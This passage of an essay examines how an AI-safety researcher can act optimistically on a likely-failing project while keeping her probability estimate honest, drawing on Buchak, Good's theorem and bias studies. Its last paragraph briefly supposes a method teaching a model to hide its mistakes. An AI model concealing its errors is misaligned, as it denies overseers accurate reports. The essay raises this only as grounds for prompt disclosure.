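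Her evidence may also be too vague to support a single number. If it supports only a range, such as 5% to 30%, she should report the range. She may still need one figure to make a decision, and she may be tempted to choose a different one each time. Lennertz gives an example with two bets on tomorrow's weather. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But a person whose credence in rain ranges from 10% to 80% could refuse the first bet by using 80% and the second by using 10%, and so miss the guaranteed $5. A researcher makes the same sort of mistake if she tells her funder 30% but uses 5% when deciding how carefully to check her results. She can avoid it by writing down one figure and changing it only for reasons that bear on the odds.

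### Why faith is riskier

Some people want a firmer commitment than acceptance. In *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, Buchak (2012) defines faith in a claim as taking a risk on it and preferring to commit rather than wait for more evidence. For example, a man who has faith in his wife doesn't open an envelope that would show whether she has been unfaithful, at least not to decide whether to stay.

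Buchak rejects the idea that faith means acting as if one's credence were higher than it is. Answering a question is an action, so a person who always acted this way would have to lie when asked what she believed. If she acted as if she were certain, she would also have to stake a million dollars to win a penny. Both objections apply to a researcher who always acts as if success were certain, but not to one who does so only while working.

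Faith in Buchak's sense doesn't change a person's credence, but unlike acceptance, it makes her less ready to stop when bad evidence arrives. A researcher who merely accepts that her project will succeed can stop after a bad test result. If she has faith in the project, she has decided to continue without waiting for the result, and would continue even after at least some bad news.

Suppose her project has a 15% chance of success, success is worth 100, the first stage costs 2 and the second costs 8. A free test takes place between the stages. Projects that would eventually succeed pass it 90% of the time, and projects that wouldn't pass it 40% of the time. If she commits to both stages in advance, on faith, the project is worth 0.15 × 100 − 10 = 5. If she stops after a failed test, it is worth 0.135 × 100 − 0.475 × 8 − 2 = 7.7. A failed test lowers the chance of success from 15% to about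 3%, which is too low to justify the second stage. Stopping after a failed test carries a 1.5% chance of abandoning a project that would have worked, but it is still worth 2.7 more on average than committing in advance.

This agrees with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. For anyone who maximizes expected value, looking at evidence before deciding never makes the expected result worse if looking has no drawbacks. Faith can therefore be better by this standard only if looking has drawbacks. In the example, the researcher should commit in advance only if running the test would itself lower the expected result by more than 2.7, perhaps by delaying the project.

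Buchak also defends faith for people who give extra weight to bad outcomes. In *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence* (Buchak 2017), Mary must choose a business partner. She is 90% confident that her colleague Andy is innocent of fraud, and an investigation report is due soon. Partnering with Andy is worth 9 if he is innocent and −1 if he is guilty, while partnering with Bob is worth 7 either way. An unfavorable report would lower her confidence in Andy's innocence to 83%. Andy would still have the higher ordinary expected value, but if Mary is cautious enough, she would choose Bob. By Buchak's measure, which allows for this caution, committing to Andy now scores 7.1, compared with 7.05 for waiting for the report.

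This is a narrow win under favorable conditions. Mary starts confident, she has a lot of evidence about Andy, and the report can't prove much. The researcher, by contrast, starts at 15%, and her test is quite informative. Buchak's argument suits a marriage or a long course of study better, because someone who reconsidered after every discouraging week might never finish. Buchak doesn't require people to keep faith through every piece of bad news, and she expects them to keep updating their credences, which is why faith can feel uncomfortable.

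She also observes that someone may have faith that their car will start when they are driving to work, but not when they are carrying an organ to a hospital. A researcher's faith should have a similar limit. She may spend a year of her own time on a method without asking for more evidence, but a company needs the test before relying on the method.

### How optimism leaks

The main objection to working optimism is that it will change what the researcher believes. A researcher who spends five days a week assuming success may find that her estimate of its probability has risen from 15% to 30% without her deciding to raise it. Her attention, her past choices and the people around her have gradually changed how strong the evidence looks.

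Attention is a problem because people argue with bad news more than with good news. In a 2006 study by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, participants judged political arguments after being told to set their feelings aside. Those with the strongest views and the most knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, mainly finding fault. They averaged more than six critical thoughts per opposing argument, but only about half of one per argument for their own side. A researcher who checks every failed run for errors but accepts every good one will end up with results that favor her method.

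Committing to a project also makes a person want to have been right. Psychologists call it *escalation of commitment* when people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students decided which division of a company should receive research money. Those who learned that their choice had done badly then gave it more of the next round of funding than students who had inherited the same failure from somebody else. The researcher has chosen her project in public and may have hired people to work on it, so she probably has more to defend than Staw's students did.

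A researcher's colleagues affect her judgment because people trust evidence more when it comes from someone they respect, and they tend to respect those who agree with them. If her team shares her working optimism, she may count four colleagues repeating her own confidence as four independent opinions.

These effects could compound. In 2026 an alignment researcher who had previously studied cognitive bias for an American intelligence program tried to estimate their combined size. The researcher multiplied together the biases in how people frame a question and select, judge and remember evidence, and included the influence of other people on each step. Several of the inputs were guesses. In this model, bias multiplies the odds a person assigns by about 1.4 for someone who is very careful, by 2.3 for a scientist who reads both sides but is attached to one way of framing the question, and by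 6.6 for a typical participant in psychology experiments. If a project deserved a 15% chance of success, these three people would give it 20%, 29% and 54%.

The figures are too rough to use as a correction, but even modest leakage can change a decision. Suppose a funder can support either this project or a rival that has a 20% chance of success and would be just as valuable if it succeeded. If optimism raises the researcher's estimate from 15% to 25%, her expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.01, but the funder chooses the wrong project.

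Motivation can also bias credence towards pessimism. Some people in AI safety take pride in facing the prospect of doom squarely. A researcher known for her realism can become as attached to that role as to her project, and may find good news embarrassing.

### Looking confident and sounding doubtful

A second objection is that the split is insincere even if her credence stays at 15%, because colleagues learn from what she does as well as what she says. A recruit who sees her working late and booking computer time for the final experiment may conclude that she secretly thinks the project will succeed, and turn down a safer job to join it.

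She can mostly prevent this by explaining what her confidence is for. "I think this will probably fail, and I'm going to work on it as if it won't" accurately describes her state of mind. Fleisher's convention of endorsement works similarly, but only among specialists. The recruit needs to hear the 15% before he resigns from his old job, and putting it in an appendix won't help him if everyone in the office talks as though success were certain.

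Calm can mislead people about what someone believes as easily as enthusiasm can. When journalists ask Yudkowsky how he copes with the end of the world, he sometimes answers that he has a great distaste for drama and remembers that it isn't about him. Someone who expects him to look tortured might conclude from his composure that he doesn't mean what he says. But people differ in how they show distress, so his stated forecast is better evidence of what he believes than his manner is.

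In his 2022 post on dying with dignity, Yudkowsky distinguished hiding distress in public from lying. He advised people not to run through the streets wailing, because others would then associate the truth about AI with people who can't control themselves. They could break down in private or with a trusted friend. But he rejected pretending that everything was fine to keep up morale. He argued that if good people lie whenever it seems helpful, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can't coordinate even with one another. He also thought that after years of comforting lies, they would find it hard to use a real opportunity, because they would first have to persuade everyone to believe them again.

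Reassurance is informative only if it depends on how the work is going. Suppose half of a project's weeks go well. If the researcher says "it's going well" after 90% of the good weeks and 10% of the bad ones, a colleague who hears it should raise his credence that the week was good from 50% to 90%. If she says it every week to keep his spirits up, his credence should stay at 50%, and if he realizes why she says it, he probably won't be encouraged either.

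Honest reporting can be professionally risky, however. One effective altruist quit a job and flew across the country for a two-week work trial at a prominent organization in the movement, but wasn't hired. The stated concern was slow progress with a technical framework, but the applicant later learned that their file also described them as "a bit of a downer." Colleagues elsewhere found them unusually positive. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show that pessimism was why they weren't hired. But an organization that records gloom as a fault gives its staff a reason to keep pessimistic estimates to themselves.

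The same person, who edits AI safety research, divides optimism and realism much as the researcher does. They prefer to be optimistic at work because ambitious projects need people who assume that problems have solutions. When deciding where to donate, they redid the arithmetic and concluded that their money would do more good preventing malaria. A reader objected that the arithmetic multiplied several made-up probabilities, and may well be right. The estimate can still be inaccurate even though separating the two roles keeps the editor from basing it on enthusiasm.

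### Keeping the estimate honest

The researcher can't check every thought for signs that her working optimism is influencing her reports, so she needs arrangements that work even when she doesn't notice that influence. The evidence for such arrangements comes mostly from other fields.

She should write down her 15% forecast and her reasons before she hires anyone or announces the project, because memories of past forecasts are unreliable. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, the students tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened. A dated note gives her a more reliable record to compare with her present confidence.

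The researcher can set stopping conditions in advance. In the two-stage example, she would write "stop if the test fails" before running the test. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, people put less money into a losing product when they had first set a minimum target and agreed to change course if they missed it. A stopping rule can also provide some of the steadiness that Buchak wants from faith. If the researcher has decided that only the test counts, she needn't reconsider the project after every setback, but she still looks at the evidence that matters. The condition should be as unambiguous as one of Dewar's signposts.

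People outside a project may be too gloomy about it, but they have less reason to defend the plan. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days on average and took about 56. Observers who predicted how long other students would take on a task tended to overestimate the time. New managers can also admit a mistake that wasn't theirs, and a later study of Californian banks by Staw and his colleagues found that banks were more likely to write off bad loans after their senior managers had changed.

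It may help to have the method checked by someone who wants it to fail. In a 2002 experiment by Erica Dawson and colleagues, participants chose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About half chose correctly when the rule implied that they might die young, compared with roughly 15% when they had no such reason to want it disproved. A rival researcher might look just as hard for flaws in the method.

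The researcher should collect these estimates before she reveals her own. Jan Lorenz and his colleagues found in 2011 that people's guesses converge once they can see one another's answers, which makes a group look surer than its information warrants. She can also report two figures, one based on her own reading of the evidence and one that takes other people's opinions into account, so that colleagues don't count the same opinion twice. Even so, independent outsiders may all be wrong about alignment. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that expert intuition can be trusted only when it comes from a regular environment and plenty of practice with clear feedback, neither of which is available to forecasters of very advanced AI.

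She might separate deciding from doing by reviewing the project on the first Friday of every third month and not reconsidering it in between. At each review, she would write down a new estimate before looking at the old one, check her stopping conditions and read what the outsiders think. Research on the deliberative and implemental mindsets gives this some support, but it didn't test whether scheduled reviews keep forecasts unbiased. Patients with double awareness do something similar, though to live well rather than to make better predictions.

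A schedule also needs an exception for danger. If a test suggests that her method is teaching a model to hide its mistakes, the researcher should immediately tell the people who rely on the method, even if the next review is two months away.
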